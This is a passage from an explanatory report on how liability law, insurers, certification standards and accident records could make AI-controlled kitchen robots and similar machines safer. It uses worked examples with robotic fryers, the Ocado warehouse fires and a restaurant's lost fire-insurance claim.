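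Even if the insurer knows nothing about a firm's care, full cover can also discourage risky activity, because the premium makes the firm pay for the harm it is likely to cause. Insurers can usually measure how much a customer does more easily than how carefully it does it. Shavell's examples are miles driven and gallons of oil shipped. A robotic fryer can count its own baskets, so an insurer could charge per thousand baskets. A restaurant facing the full cost might then fry less or not rent the machine.

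### How liability law changes the numbers

The assumption that a firm pays for every accident doesn't fit a restaurant, which usually owes compensation only if it was negligent. Under the negligence formula from the previous section, a restaurant without the sensor is negligent, because the sensor costs $6,000 a year and prevents $10,000 in expected harm. If courts make no mistakes, installing it removes the restaurant's liability completely. Avoiding that liability is worth $20,000 a year to a rich firm and $6,000 to a firm with only $300,000, just enough to cover the sensor. Negligence law can therefore be better than strict liability at making a poor firm careful.

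A sensible firm would spend $6,000 to avoid liability rather than $20,000 on insurance that lets it be negligent. Shavell explains that firms still buy liability insurance because courts make mistakes and employees have lapses that no manager can prevent. He expects insurance to cover those lapses but exclude deliberate decisions, such as a company policy of ignoring a safety rule. On this reasoning, an insurer should pay if a cook overfills the basket, but perhaps not if head office tells cooks to disconnect the sensor.

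Some firms also escape liability because the victim can't prove what happened or can't afford to sue. Suppose only half the victims of fryer accidents win compensation from a firm that should pay all of them. The insurer now expects to pay $10,000 a year without the sensor and $5,000 with it, so the largest discount it can offer is $5,000. The sensor costs $6,000, so the firm declines it, even though the insurer can check for free whether it is installed. At least 60% of the victims would have to win before the discount covered the cost. An insurer can only reward a manufacturer for avoiding claims that the insurer would have had to pay, so the new EU rules that help victims prove a defect could make insurers more useful for safety.

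### What tools do insurers have?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. Their article *Outsourcing regulation* (2012) lists seven tools that insurers use before a loss and four that they use afterwards. Most of the examples in this table come from the shorter version published by the Cato Institute, but those for deductibles, refusals and exclusions are invented.

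| When | Tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Premiums that depend on risk | Car owners with a Lojack anti-theft transmitter often get 20% off |
| Before | Deductibles and copayments | A restaurant pays the first $5,000 of a loss |
| Before | Refusal to insure | A kitchen without fire suppression gets no policy |
| Before | Coaching | Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings |
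| Before | Private safety codes | Insurers developed many fire standards that lawmakers later accepted |
| Before | Safety research | Car insurers run an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes |
| Before | Influence on government | Car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags |
| After | Claims management | Adjusters use simple rules to decide who was at fault |
| After | Limiting the damage | Customers must take reasonable steps to stop a loss getting worse |
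| After | Exclusions | The insurer doesn't pay for harm that the customer intended |
| After | Checking the application again | The insurer cancels the policy if the customer lied about something important |

Insurers have a reason to reduce risk because, once a customer has paid the premium, they keep more of it if there are fewer accidents. Competition also pushes them to reward safety. If one insurer charges $20,000 and a rival charges $11,000 to firms that install a $6,000 sensor, the rival's customers pay $17,000 in total and save $3,000.

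An insurer may also value a precaution more than its customer does. Lojack, a hidden tracking device, makes stealing any car riskier because thieves can't tell which cars have it. The owner who buys it gets only a small part of that benefit, while an insurer with thousands of customers in the same city gets much more. Similarly, one restaurant's near miss with a robotic fryer could help an insurer warn the other restaurants it covers.

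Ben-Shahar and Logue use this to support strict liability for products. A health insurer doesn't know which products its customers use, and doesn't charge people more for eating near robotic fryers. A product liability insurer asks a manufacturer how it designs and inspects the product, whether suppliers guarantee the parts, how many units it sells and what has gone wrong before. This partly answers Geistfeld's worry about paying twice for medical cover, because the liability insurer may prevent some injuries, though perhaps not enough to justify the extra cost.

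### Do insurers use them?

The claim that insurers' prices and conditions make their customers safer than liability alone would is known as regulation by insurance. Kenneth Abraham expects insurers to be willing to cover AI, but he is much less confident about this claim. He and the law professor Daniel Schwarcz argue that most of these tools only reduce the carelessness that insurance itself encouraged.

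Abraham and Schwarcz's objection is strongest for businesses that could pay for the harm they cause. In the sensor example, a rich firm would install the sensor without insurance, so an insurer can at best preserve that decision. The firm with $300,000 would not install it without insurance, but an insurer that can check for the sensor would change its decision, provided that someone makes the firm buy full cover.

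*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses several of Abraham and Schwarcz's other arguments. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI, and is more hopeful than they are. Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible as simply the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small deductibles can have surprisingly large effects on behaviour, and cites research on health insurance. This is plausible for a patient deciding whether to see a doctor, but an extra $50 a year seems unlikely to persuade many restaurants to buy a $6,000 sensor.

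Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer spends $200,000 working out which sensors prevent fires and persuades its customers to install them, a rival that didn't pay for the research can offer those customers a lower premium. The customers might also decide they are now safe enough to buy less insurance. Critics add that insurers sometimes charge too little to win market share, which leaves little room for a safety discount.

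More seriously, an insurer can reduce what it pays without reducing the harm. Hiring a lawyer to keep an incident report out of court may be cheaper than hiring an engineer to prevent the next incident, and critics accuse cyber insurers of choosing the lawyer. The makers of AI-controlled machines might be similarly tempted to keep a machine's data out of court, because it may be the best evidence against them. The EU's new rules reduce this temptation, since a manufacturer that withholds evidence may lose the case. Trout similarly expects clear, strict liability to make insurers prefer safety improvements to legal manoeuvres.

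Both sides agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm and that specialised insurers tend to be better at reducing it. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. A mutual's customers benefit directly when losses fall, and they have a reason to pressure a careless member because they share the cost of its accidents.

### Trout's two-step test

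Trout proposes a way to predict when insurance will reduce harm. The first step is to look for reasons why an uninsured business would take too little care. It might have too few assets, be short of cash, expect the government to rescue it, or have overconfident managers. If there is no such reason, an insurer can do little to make the business more careful.

The second step is to ask whether the insurer will do anything about it. This depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the competition it faces. The insurer's efforts must also do more good than its policy does harm through moral hazard. Trout doesn't try to measure either effect, so the test can help show where to look for a benefit, but not how large it will be.

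Trout finds much less to gain from insurance for small risks and for product accidents, in which the victim is a customer. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, so manufacturers already have a reason to make safe ones. That reason is weaker if customers can't judge a product's safety, if safety research is expensive and rivals can copy it, or if one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation. Insurers may help in these cases. For example, an insurer's certificate is more believable than a manufacturer's advertisement because the insurer loses money if the certificate is wrong.

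This finding deserves more trust than a purely favourable one would, because Trout's employer would presumably like to sell insurance for small risks too. The company did not fund the research, although Trout later proposes compulsory insurance for leading AI developers. The paper is mainly about those developers and treats an accident as catastrophic only above $100 million, so almost any kitchen fire would count as small.

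Many accidents that fall under product liability law also aren't product accidents in Trout's sense. A cook can sue the fryer's manufacturer, but he didn't choose the fryer and can't switch to a competitor's. The same is true of a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi. The market protects the cook only if the restaurant's owner cares about his injuries, or about the workers' compensation premium, when choosing the next fryer.

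### A small restaurant

A small restaurant often has too few assets to pay for the damage from a serious fire, so an insurer could add a lot to its incentive to prevent one. Diners may stop coming if the food is bad, but they put little pressure on the restaurant over fire safety because they can't see whether the fryer has a second sensor.

However, the owner may have more to lose than the restaurant's current assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm also loses its future profits. If the restaurant has $300,000 in assets and its future profits are worth another $400,000, a fire that closes it permanently costs the owner $700,000. This is above the $600,000 threshold, so the owner installs the sensor. An owner who already expects to close next year has much less reason to install it. Studies of firms in financial trouble find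 more workplace injuries or less safe products, though a lack of money for repairs could also explain this.

The second step is less promising, because insurers usually give small customers a standard policy and little individual attention. The Kirkland neighbourhood associations' annual premium wouldn't cover the $5,000 check. Experience rating isn't much help either. A restaurant with a 2% chance of a serious fire each year would have one about every fifty years, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is careful. The Cato Institute article reports evidence that experience rating in workers' compensation has improved safety, but especially at larger firms.

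Insurance could make a small restaurant much more careful, but its actual effect is probably much smaller. It is more likely to work for a chain with 200 identical kitchens, because an insurer can assess one design and spread the cost of the assessment across all of them.

### A robot start-up

A start-up that makes robotic fryers has even more reasons to take too little care. It may have little money and be rushing to win customers before a rival does. Safety research also costs more per machine when a company has few machines. A $140,000 test programme costs $10,000 per fryer for a company with 14 fryers, but only $140 per fryer for one with 1,000.

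Founders also tend to be optimistic. Suppose a founder believes the chance of an accident is 0.2% a year and the sensor would reduce it to 0.1%. Even if the company could pay the full $1,000,000, the founder would expect the sensor to save only $1,000 a year and would reject it. An insurer that quotes a premium of $20,000 without the sensor and $10,000 with it could correct this mistake.

Trout's finding about product accidents is least convincing for AI-controlled machines. A restaurant that rents a robotic fryer is a customer, but it can't judge the fryer's vision model and has hardly any accident history to consult. An insurer with access to the manufacturer's tests could judge the risk better.

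The insurer might not try, though. According to Trout, insurers often enter a new market by selling small or limited policies without studying the risk closely, then learn its cost from later claims. They may also charge too little at first to attract customers and collect data. A start-up could then have a cheap policy that reassures restaurants even though nobody has properly examined its machine. A restaurant chain could give the insurer more reason to examine the machine by refusing to rent fryers from any company without a large policy.

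### A large manufacturer

A large, well-known manufacturer can pay for the damage from an ordinary fire and wants restaurants to keep buying its machines. Installing the sensor would save it the full $10,000, so it has good reason to install it without an insurer's help. Trout's finding seems right for this kind of accident.

A large manufacturer may not buy much insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report written partly by staff of the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, predicts that manufacturers of driverless cars will be better able than individual drivers to bear their own losses. A company that bears its own losses avoids moral hazard but has no outside insurer checking its work. Some companies set up a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers only them. Trout expects captives to do little about overconfidence or a race for customers,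 because a captive has the same interests as its parent company.

A manufacturer has less reason to prevent an accident that affects many machines at once if the damage would exceed its assets. Suppose a faulty update causes fires in 2,000 kitchens, with $1 million of damage in each, and the manufacturer has $500 million in assets. It can lose only a quarter of the $2 billion in damage, so a precaution that prevents $4 of expected harm saves it only $1. The manufacturer is judgment-proof for this accident, though it could easily pay for a single fire. Its managers may also have moved to other jobs before such a rare event happens.

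Insurers have more reason to pay attention to customers with large policies. Trout reports, from conversations with people in the industry, that policies above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of insurers' effort. An insurer with that much at stake can afford engineers to examine the manufacturer's updates. But insurers also limit or exclude coverage for very large losses, and an insurer that has excluded losses from faulty updates has no financial reason to prevent them.

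## What could an insurer demand before covering a machine, and would it measure safety?

To tell which machines are safer, an insurer could ask a restaurant for a certificate from an independent laboratory, results of tests in the restaurant's own kitchen, or records of the machine's past operation. The certificate is the cheapest to check because one laboratory's work covers every restaurant that rents the same model of fryer, but the laboratory hasn't tested the fryer under the conditions in each restaurant.

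### How a laboratory approves a product

In the United States, OSHA requires a recognised laboratory, such as UL or Intertek, to approve most electrical equipment used at work. Private standards bodies write the technical requirements. OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) describes the procedure. The laboratory tests a sample or prototype against a US standard, then inspects the factory to check that ordinary production will match the sample. If the product passes both checks, the laboratory certifies it and lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on every unit. Inspectors return from time to time to check that the factory still makes the machine the laboratory tested.

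An underwriter can check such a mark from a photograph, but also needs to know which standard it refers to. Miso Robotics (2018) announced two certificates for its early kitchen robots, one for sanitation and one for electrical safety. UL's certification of food robots still focuses mainly on electrical and fire safety, according to Slawsky (2026). A robotic fryer could pass these tests and still misjudge a full basket. Slawsky also reports that universities, hospitals and airports increasingly require certificates before they consider installing a food robot.

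The kind of approval matters too, because a salesperson could describe any of UL's services to manufacturers as "tested by UL". The services in UL's *Tailored Services for the Commercial Food Service Industry* (2021) range from a letter about an early concept, which isn't a certificate, to an evaluation of one installed machine, to a full listing for continuing production.

A 2010 OSHA bulletin warns that a repair or modification also voids the approval if it alters the product's features or design, and that an employer who keeps using the product then breaks the rule that required approval. The bulletin doesn't mention software updates, but on a strict reading, an overnight update that makes the arm move faster would void the approval. The inspector visits the factory, however, and may never learn that machines already in kitchens have changed.

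### What the robot standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2025 edition has one part for robot makers and another for integrators, with an emphasis on risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. The US version, R15.06-2025, is 374 pages long, up from 162 in the 2012 edition it replaced, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

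The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", as Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025) reports. The change matters to an underwriter because a certificate for a robot arm alone can't show whether the arm can safely work next to a cook. A slow arm may be harmless when it holds a sponge but dangerous when it holds a basket of hot oil.

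| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (R15.06 in the US) | Industrial robots and the systems built around them | Risks from a robot that moves around | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition, with a replacement in final draft in June 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment | Industrial robots and most robots in restaurants | Published |
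| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance, including humanoids | Places open to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |

These standards do not cover a robotic fryer. UL 3300 excludes robots in food establishments unless they deliver food directly to the customer, according to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), so it covers a robot that carries fries to the table but not one that cooks them. On 31 December 2025, OSHA recognised UL to test under this standard, as Learn Laws' *OSHA Expands UL LLC's NRTL Recognition to Include New Robotics Safety Standard* (2025) reports, but only for equipment that already needed a laboratory's approval.

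In *Robotic Commercial Kitchen Equipment*, UL Solutions offers voluntary testing of cooking robots to a separate document, UL 3320. It supplements the older standards for cooking appliances with requirements on injuries from working beside a robot. UL Solutions says that no existing standards "completely address all the safety and reliability risks". It sells testing, so it has a reason to point out gaps, but UL 3300 does exclude these robots.

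Robot standards rely heavily on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a limit on the arm's speed. Engineers can estimate how often one of these will fail. A common target in robotics, called performance level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would have less than a 0.4% chance of losing the function in a year, and the failure could injure someone only if they needed the function at that moment.

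Underwriters would like more numbers of this kind, but this one comes from the known failure rates of parts such as relays and sensors. Nobody has such a rate for a learned model's choices. Many designers therefore let the model choose the arm's movements but add a simpler controller that stops the arm if it goes too fast or too far. A certificate for that controller is useful whatever the model does, provided that stopping is safe, though stopping the arm can't undo an oil spill that has already happened.

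A humanoid robot can be dangerous when it stops. Madhok gives the example of a 100 kg robot that loses power and falls on someone. When ISO members proposed a standard for balancing robots, they explained that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry.

The ISO draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, fills only part of this gap. It applies to workplaces that restrict public access, leaves integration into a particular job to a second part, and doesn't cover dangerous loads such as molten metal. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so an insurer probably can't ask for a certificate before 2028. An insurer covering a humanoid in a hotel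 would need something closer to ISO 13482. The revision of that standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, deals with physical contact between robots and people.

China may make some requirements for humanoid robots compulsory. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including electrical and mechanical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The standards are still only planned, so a manufacturer can't yet certify a robot to them.

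### Europe's rule for learned safety functions

The EU comes closer to requiring an outside check on the learned model itself. Its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires outside assessment for six categories. Four are familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts. According to the European Parliament summary, the other two are safety components and machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

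A camera that recognises a hand and stops the arm performs a safety function. A model that estimates the amount of food in a basket probably doesn't, even though its mistake could start a fire. The rule could therefore miss the model that caused the hypothetical fryer fire. A manufacturer could also avoid the assessment by replacing the camera with a conventional light beam, which might be more reliable but would detect less.

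The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only models that keep learning after deployment or also models that finish training beforehand. Most learned models in use finish training beforehand, so under the narrower reading most would not need an independent assessment. An underwriter should ask the manufacturer which reading it used before assuming that anyone independent has assessed the model.

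If the rule does apply, the manufacturer can choose from the procedures listed by EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency. The assessor can examine a representative machine, check each unit, or approve the manufacturer's whole system for design and testing. For a fryer that receives new software every month, the last may be most useful to an insurer, because the version examined would soon be out of date.

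According to IBF Solutions, the manufacturer's own risk assessment must cover foreseeable dangers from the ways the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. This is demanding, and while preparing the new rules, the European Commission was concerned about whether manufacturers could fully assess machine learning before sale, and about later updates that change a machine's behaviour.

In July 2026 the European Union's AI omnibus changed how the AI Act applies to these machines. Manufacturers had faced two overlapping sets of rules. The omnibus removes machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for these to apply. They must reflect the AI Act's provisions on areas such as risk management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the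 reporting of serious incidents, all of which an insurer would want.

The outside assessment still starts in January 2027, but for about eighteen months assessors may have only general safety requirements to apply to a learned safety function. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation, though manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. It adds that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, two similar robots could receive certificates based on quite different tests.

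### Tests where the machine will work

In a site risk assessment, someone walks around the kitchen and lists who comes near the fryer, what could hurt them, and what would prevent it. Madhok cites research by the New South Wales government, which found that incomplete assessments of collaborative robots can leave dangers unnoticed until an injury or a near miss. Standards bodies now also write standards for the businesses that use robots. A US standard from September 2026 sets out what users of industrial mobile robots must do in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

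The most important requirement may be that staff cut the power before clearing a jam. Most of the US robot deaths that Layne studied happened during maintenance, so an insurer has better evidence for checking this than for asking almost any question about AI. An insurer can also observe this directly.

Other tests produce numbers. In a force test, a technician puts a sensor where a hand might get trapped and measures how hard the arm presses. ISO's 2016 guidance set limits of 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kg) for a trapped hand or finger and 65 newtons for the face. In a stopping test, the technician measures how long the arm takes to stop after the camera detects somebody.

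Suppose the camera needs 0.1 seconds to react and the arm another 0.4 seconds to stop. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm reacts to anyone who comes within 0.9 metres of its reach, the kitchen passes. Now suppose a software update gives the camera a more accurate but slower model, which needs 0.3 seconds. The hardware is unchanged, but the person now covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres before the arm stops, and can walk into it while it is still moving.

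Testers can also cause faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. They cover the camera, unplug a sensor, delay a message or cut the power, then check whether the machine stops safely. This works well for faults that somebody can list. But a learned model can also fail when every part is working, because of steam, glare or a new shape of basket, so testers need to include unusual scenes too.

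A fryer that passes a safety test in one restaurant may fail it in another. The second kitchen may have a door behind the arm, or a wall where a push that would otherwise be harmless could trap someone's hand. Even in a chain of identical kitchens, somebody should visit each one with a short checklist. After an update, the manufacturer can replay thousands of recorded scenes overnight, but a stopping test needs a person in the room, so an insurer could reasonably require a new one only when the update affects sensing, speed or braking.

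### Who has the records?

An event log records what a machine actually did, while certificates and tests describe what it should do. The log includes the machine's stops, speed, software version and any staff overrides. An insurer can combine it with the customer's past claims and with near misses, such as a basket that tipped without burning anyone.

Some insurers are already investing in live machine data. Upstream, which monitors connected vehicles and whose backers include the insurers MSI Insurance and Nationwide, announced in October 2026 that it would expand to robots, humanoids and drones. *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Yoav Levy, who points out that a robot can cause the same damage whether it was hacked, had faulty software or was set up wrongly. Continuous data could show which of these happened and therefore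 which insurer should pay.

It is less clear that the data affects anyone's premium. Hinton asked whether the two insurers use it in underwriting, and Upstream didn't answer. The company also wouldn't say how many of the 40 million machines it monitors are not vehicles, or what it can do for a fleet that reports very little data. For now, Upstream's case is better evidence that machine data helps settle claims than that it helps prevent them.

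The restaurant often can't hand over the data because the manufacturer holds it. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given a business that buys or rents a connected machine a right to the data its use generates, and the business can ask the manufacturer to share that data with someone else, such as an insurer. The right doesn't cover everything the manufacturer works out from the data. In the United States, access depends mostly on the rental contract, so an underwriter who wants the logs should check that the contract provides for them before the restaurant signs it.

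Both businesses also have reasons not to record or report problems. A restaurant may expect a higher premium if it reports ten near misses, and its lawyer may worry about how a jury would view them. *Emerging Liability Exposures in Advanced Manufacturing*, a paper from the insurance broker IMA, describes courts and regulators asking whether a system gave an alert, whether anyone reviewed it, and why they overrode it. A factory that logs every alert therefore creates evidence against itself whenever it ignores one.

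An insurer can reduce underreporting by requiring a log of near misses and promising not to raise the premium because of them. It can also compare the number of reports with the machine's own count of emergency stops. A kitchen with 300 stops and no reported near misses is probably underreporting.

Privacy rules may conflict with an insurer's need for records. The Chinese plans include a standard on ethical design that would give each humanoid a unique, unalterable code, and this would help an insurer match a robot to its history. But 周 and 张 report that the same standard would require companies to delete data within set periods and destroy it irreversibly when they scrap a robot. An insurer would have to copy any data it might need for a late claim before the company deletes it, if the law allowed that.

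### What does a clean record prove?

If serious injuries from a type of robot occur independently, at an average rate of r per robot per year, the chance of seeing none in n robot-years is e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, which is the highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

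The last column below shows how much an insurer might have to charge for each robot at the upper bound, if a serious injury costs $1 million.

| Robot-years without a serious injury | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Expected yearly cost at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21% | $214,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |

A small fleet's record can't by itself justify a low price. Miso's 14 fryers would need about 36 years to accumulate 500 robot-years and 214 years to accumulate 3,000, while 3,871 driverless taxis accumulate 3,000 vehicle-years in just over nine months. A single injury raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 robot-years with one injury show only that the rate is below about 0.16%. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, and a sensible underwriter would also consider how the machine works and how similar machines have behaved.

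The same rule applies to tests. If a fryer handles 300 test baskets without a spill, the upper bound on its spill rate is 1% per basket. A kitchen that cooks 200 baskets a day could still average two spills a day.

When the model changes, the earlier record becomes weaker evidence of safety. The strictest insurer would restart the count after every update, and with monthly updates 14 fryers would never collect much more than one robot-year per version. A less strict insurer might give the old record half weight. Then 3,000 robot-years with the old model and 500 with the new one would count as 2,000, and the bound would be 0.15%. The right weight depends on what changed, so no formula can supply it. The old record should count for more after an update that lets the robot recognise a new kind of fries than after one that changes how it controls its arm.

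Shared software causes a bigger problem. One bad update could affect every robot at once, so the insurer should count updates as well as robot-years. After 20 updates without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one is bad is still about 14%, whether the updates went to 14 machines or 14,000. A large fleet can therefore have an excellent injury record that provides very little evidence about accumulation risk, the risk of many claims from a single cause.

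Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. If staff record two a year at each of 14 fryers, the insurer has 28 to study. If the yearly count falls to 14 after new splash guards are fitted, chance alone would seldom explain the drop. The insurer still has to assume that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries, and that staff haven't stopped recording them.

### How an insurer makes a demand stick

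The insurer can refuse to cover a fryer that has no certificate, but this works only if the restaurant needs the cover and can't get it from another insurer. It can charge more instead, though the restaurant may then pay the extra and go without the certificate. It can also add an endorsement that makes a test or a log a condition of coverage, or deny a claim if the restaurant gave false answers on its application.

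According to Madhok, insurers are adding questions about AI to their application forms, and poor controls might lead to exclusions or higher rates. IMA reports that insurers ask who controls the training data, how often anyone reviews the model, and what happens when the system and a human disagree. It adds that manufacturers without clear answers face tighter terms and bear more of each loss themselves. This may be true, but the article IMA cites for it is about AI in health insurance decisions.

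*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to require good AI governance for full cover instead of excluding AI. It cites cyber insurers, who ask customers detailed questions about their security. Asking such questions is better than excluding the risk if the insurer checks the answers. But most of what the piece recommends is documentation, and a restaurant could document its fryer thoroughly even while the fryer's camera is covered in grease.

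A badly worded condition can also make a machine less safe. If an endorsement covers the fryer only while it runs the software version that the laboratory tested, the restaurant would lose its cover by installing an urgent safety update. A better condition would require the manufacturer to try each update on a few machines first, keep the previous version available, and repeat any tests whose results the update could change.

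Courts and legislatures also limit when insurers can deny claims. In the United Kingdom, the Insurance Act 2015 generally prevents an insurer from using a broken condition to deny a claim if the breach couldn't have increased the risk of the loss that actually happened. If the robot's arm hits a cook, the insurer can't normally refuse to pay because nobody had cleaned the hood. A condition is therefore most enforceable when it concerns the particular accident the insurer is worried about.

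### Two fires at Ocado

Property insurers have long set conditions for warehouses, and their standards for automated ones concentrate on the building. FM, an American mutual insurer, publishes a data sheet on protecting automatic storage systems. Its sprinkler recommendations depend on details such as storage height and container type, which an inspector can check without understanding the robots' software.

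Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses in which wheeled robots travel across the top of a grid and lift plastic crates from the stacks below. In February 2019 an electrical fault in a battery charging unit at its Andover warehouse set fire to the plastic lid of a robot, and the fire destroyed the building. In July 2021 three robots collided on the grid at its Erith warehouse and started a fire that damaged only a small part of the grid. The warehouse soon reopened.

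The Andover fire began with a hazard that laboratories and property insurers know well. An electrical test might have found the fault in the charger, and an inspector could have asked why the robots had plastic lids. The Erith fire was different because the robots' movements caused the collision that started it. A property insurer would struggle to predict such a collision, but it can insist on sprinklers, early detection and access for firefighters, which limit the damage whatever the robots do. Ocado didn't blame a learned model for either fire, but the same precautions would help if one were at fault.

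The warehouses also show why a good record per robot can mislead a property insurer. A thousand robots sharing a grid accumulate 3,000 robot-years in three years. If there is no fire in that time, the upper bound on the fire rate is 0.1% per robot per year, which still allows an average of one fire a year in that building.

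## What do insurers already require in commercial kitchens, and what changes when a robot cooks?

The fire protection above a restaurant's fryers, like the sprinklers in Ocado's warehouses, works the same way whatever starts the fire. Restaurant insurers have required it for decades, so a restaurant that installs a robotic fryer already has many conditions attached to its insurance.

US fire departments respond to more than 9,000 fires a year in eating and drinking places, or very roughly one for every hundred such places, according to the National Restaurant Association. In 2010–2014, cooking equipment caused 61% of the fires but only 38% of the damage, according to National Firefighter's *Structure Fires in Eating and Drinking Establishments*. That works out to about $14,000 per cooking fire, compared with $52,000 for a fire that began in wiring or lighting. Cooking fires may do less damage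 because they usually start under an extinguishing system with staff nearby, while a wiring fire can start inside a wall at night. Deep fryers accounted for 24% of all fires in these places in 2004–2008, according to *U.S. Structure Fires in Eating and Drinking Establishments* (2011).

### How a kitchen puts out a fryer fire

The main rules are in NFPA 96, a commercial cooking standard from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. It becomes law where a state or city adopts it. It requires a hood with grease filters, a duct to the outside and an automatic extinguishing system for any cooking that gives off smoke or greasy vapour. A deep fryer also needs a second switch that cuts the heat if the oil reaches 475°F (246°C), and either a barrier or a 16-inch gap between it and any open flame.

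Much of NFPA 96 concerns upkeep. A contractor must service the extinguishing system every six months. Someone must also inspect the hood and duct for grease every three months in a high-volume kitchen, every six months in a moderate-volume one, and once a year in one that is seldom used, such as a church hall's. If too much grease has built up, a contractor cleans it out.

When a fryer catches fire, the heat sets off a detector in the hood, often by melting a small metal link. The fire-suppression system then shuts off the gas or electric heat and sprays a liquid from nozzles aimed at each appliance. The liquid reacts with the hot oil to form a soapy foam, which keeps air away from the oil while it cools.

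These systems must pass a test called UL 300. Testers once used a specially made pan to imitate a fryer, and let the oil burn for one minute before setting off the system. Since 21 November 1994 they have used a real gas fryer and waited two minutes, according to the Fire Equipment Manufacturers' Association's *Recommended Practice on Upgrading Restaurant Cooking Area Fire Protection Systems* (2021). The test became harder because kitchens had changed. Restaurants had switched from animal fat to vegetable oil, partly over health concerns, according to EMC Insurance's guidance for customers. Vegetable oil ignites at a higher temperature, and newer fryers hold heat longer, so the oil could catch fire again after an older dry-powder system had put out the flames.

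### A restaurant that lost its cover

Property insurers enforce much of this through a protective safeguards endorsement, a form that lists equipment the customer must keep. The equipment may be a condition of coverage or the basis for a discount, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. Under the standard wording, the insurer doesn't pay for a fire if the customer knew of a fault in the equipment and didn't report it, or failed to keep equipment it controlled "in complete working order".

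The French King restaurant in Erving, Massachusetts, had a dry-powder fire-suppression system from before 1974. In October 2005 the kitchen caught fire, the system didn't work, and the fire did $291,000 of damage. The owner had obtained two estimates of about $3,500 for a new system but hadn't bought one. The insurer, Interstate, advanced $15,000 two days after the fire, then investigated, denied the claim and asked for the advance back.

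Gallagher (2012) explains the court's reasoning in *Restaurant's Failure to Give Notice under Protective Safeguard Endorsement Bars Fire Claim*. The restaurant argued that its service company had kept certifying the old system, and that the duty to "maintain" a system was unclear. The appeals court agreed that the word was ambiguous, because it could mean keeping the system in place or keeping it operational. But four months before the fire, a building inspector had told the restaurant that its system had failed and that he couldn't issue a new certificate until somebody fixed it. The restaurant knew about the problem and hadn't told Interstate, which was enough to lose the cover, and the court also found that the system was not in complete working order. The restaurant had to repay the $15,000, with about $6,000 in interest.

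A $3,500 system would have been worth buying if it had a 1.2% chance of preventing this loss. But Interstate could have required one before selling the policy, since the restaurant disclosed on its application that its previous insurer required a newer type. Interstate relied instead on the threat of refusing a claim, which in Shavell's theory gives a customer the same incentive as an inspection. The threat works only if the customer understands it, and Gallagher warns insurance agents that these provisions are easy to overlook.

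Having a working fire-extinguishing system isn't always enough. SDM, a security trade magazine, describes a court ruling against a restaurant whose system didn't protect the broiler where the fire began. Inspectors had already warned the owners in their reports to change the system. In another dispute, according to the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, AmGUARD refused a claim of more than $2 million because its policy required sprinklers throughout the building, which had only a restaurant's kitchen system.

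### Who made restaurants replace their old systems?

Insurers didn't invent the newer fire-suppression systems, which use liquid. The first appeared in 1964, and large chains accepted them in 1982, twelve years before the UL 300 test took effect, according to a timeline by Griffin and Morgan. From 1994, UL wouldn't approve a new system that failed the test. Fire codes then made such systems compulsory. California's code, for example, requires a liquid system in a commercial kitchen to comply with UL 300, according to the California State Fire Marshal (2009).

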